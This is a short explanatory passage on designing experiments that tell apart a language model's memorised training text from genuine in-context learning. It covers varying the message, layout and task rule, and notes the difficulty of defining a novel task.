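| The message | Use random letters or text written after the model's training |
| The layout | Change the order or the symbols that separate the pairs |
| The task | Choose the rule for the answers at random |

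For example, an experimenter could keep the key and task but replace old reviews with new ones of similar difficulty. If accuracy fell only in the reversible version, memorised reviews probably helped the model decode the mapping. Changing everything at once would be less informative, because the strangeness of the prompt alone might make a model fail.

The newness of a task is the hardest thing to establish. Fang and colleagues note that there is no simple definition of a novel task. An experimenter can choose a rule at random, but only from a set that someone has defined, such as all the ways of assigning two labels to ten words. That rule may be new to the model even if its training data included many others of the same kind.
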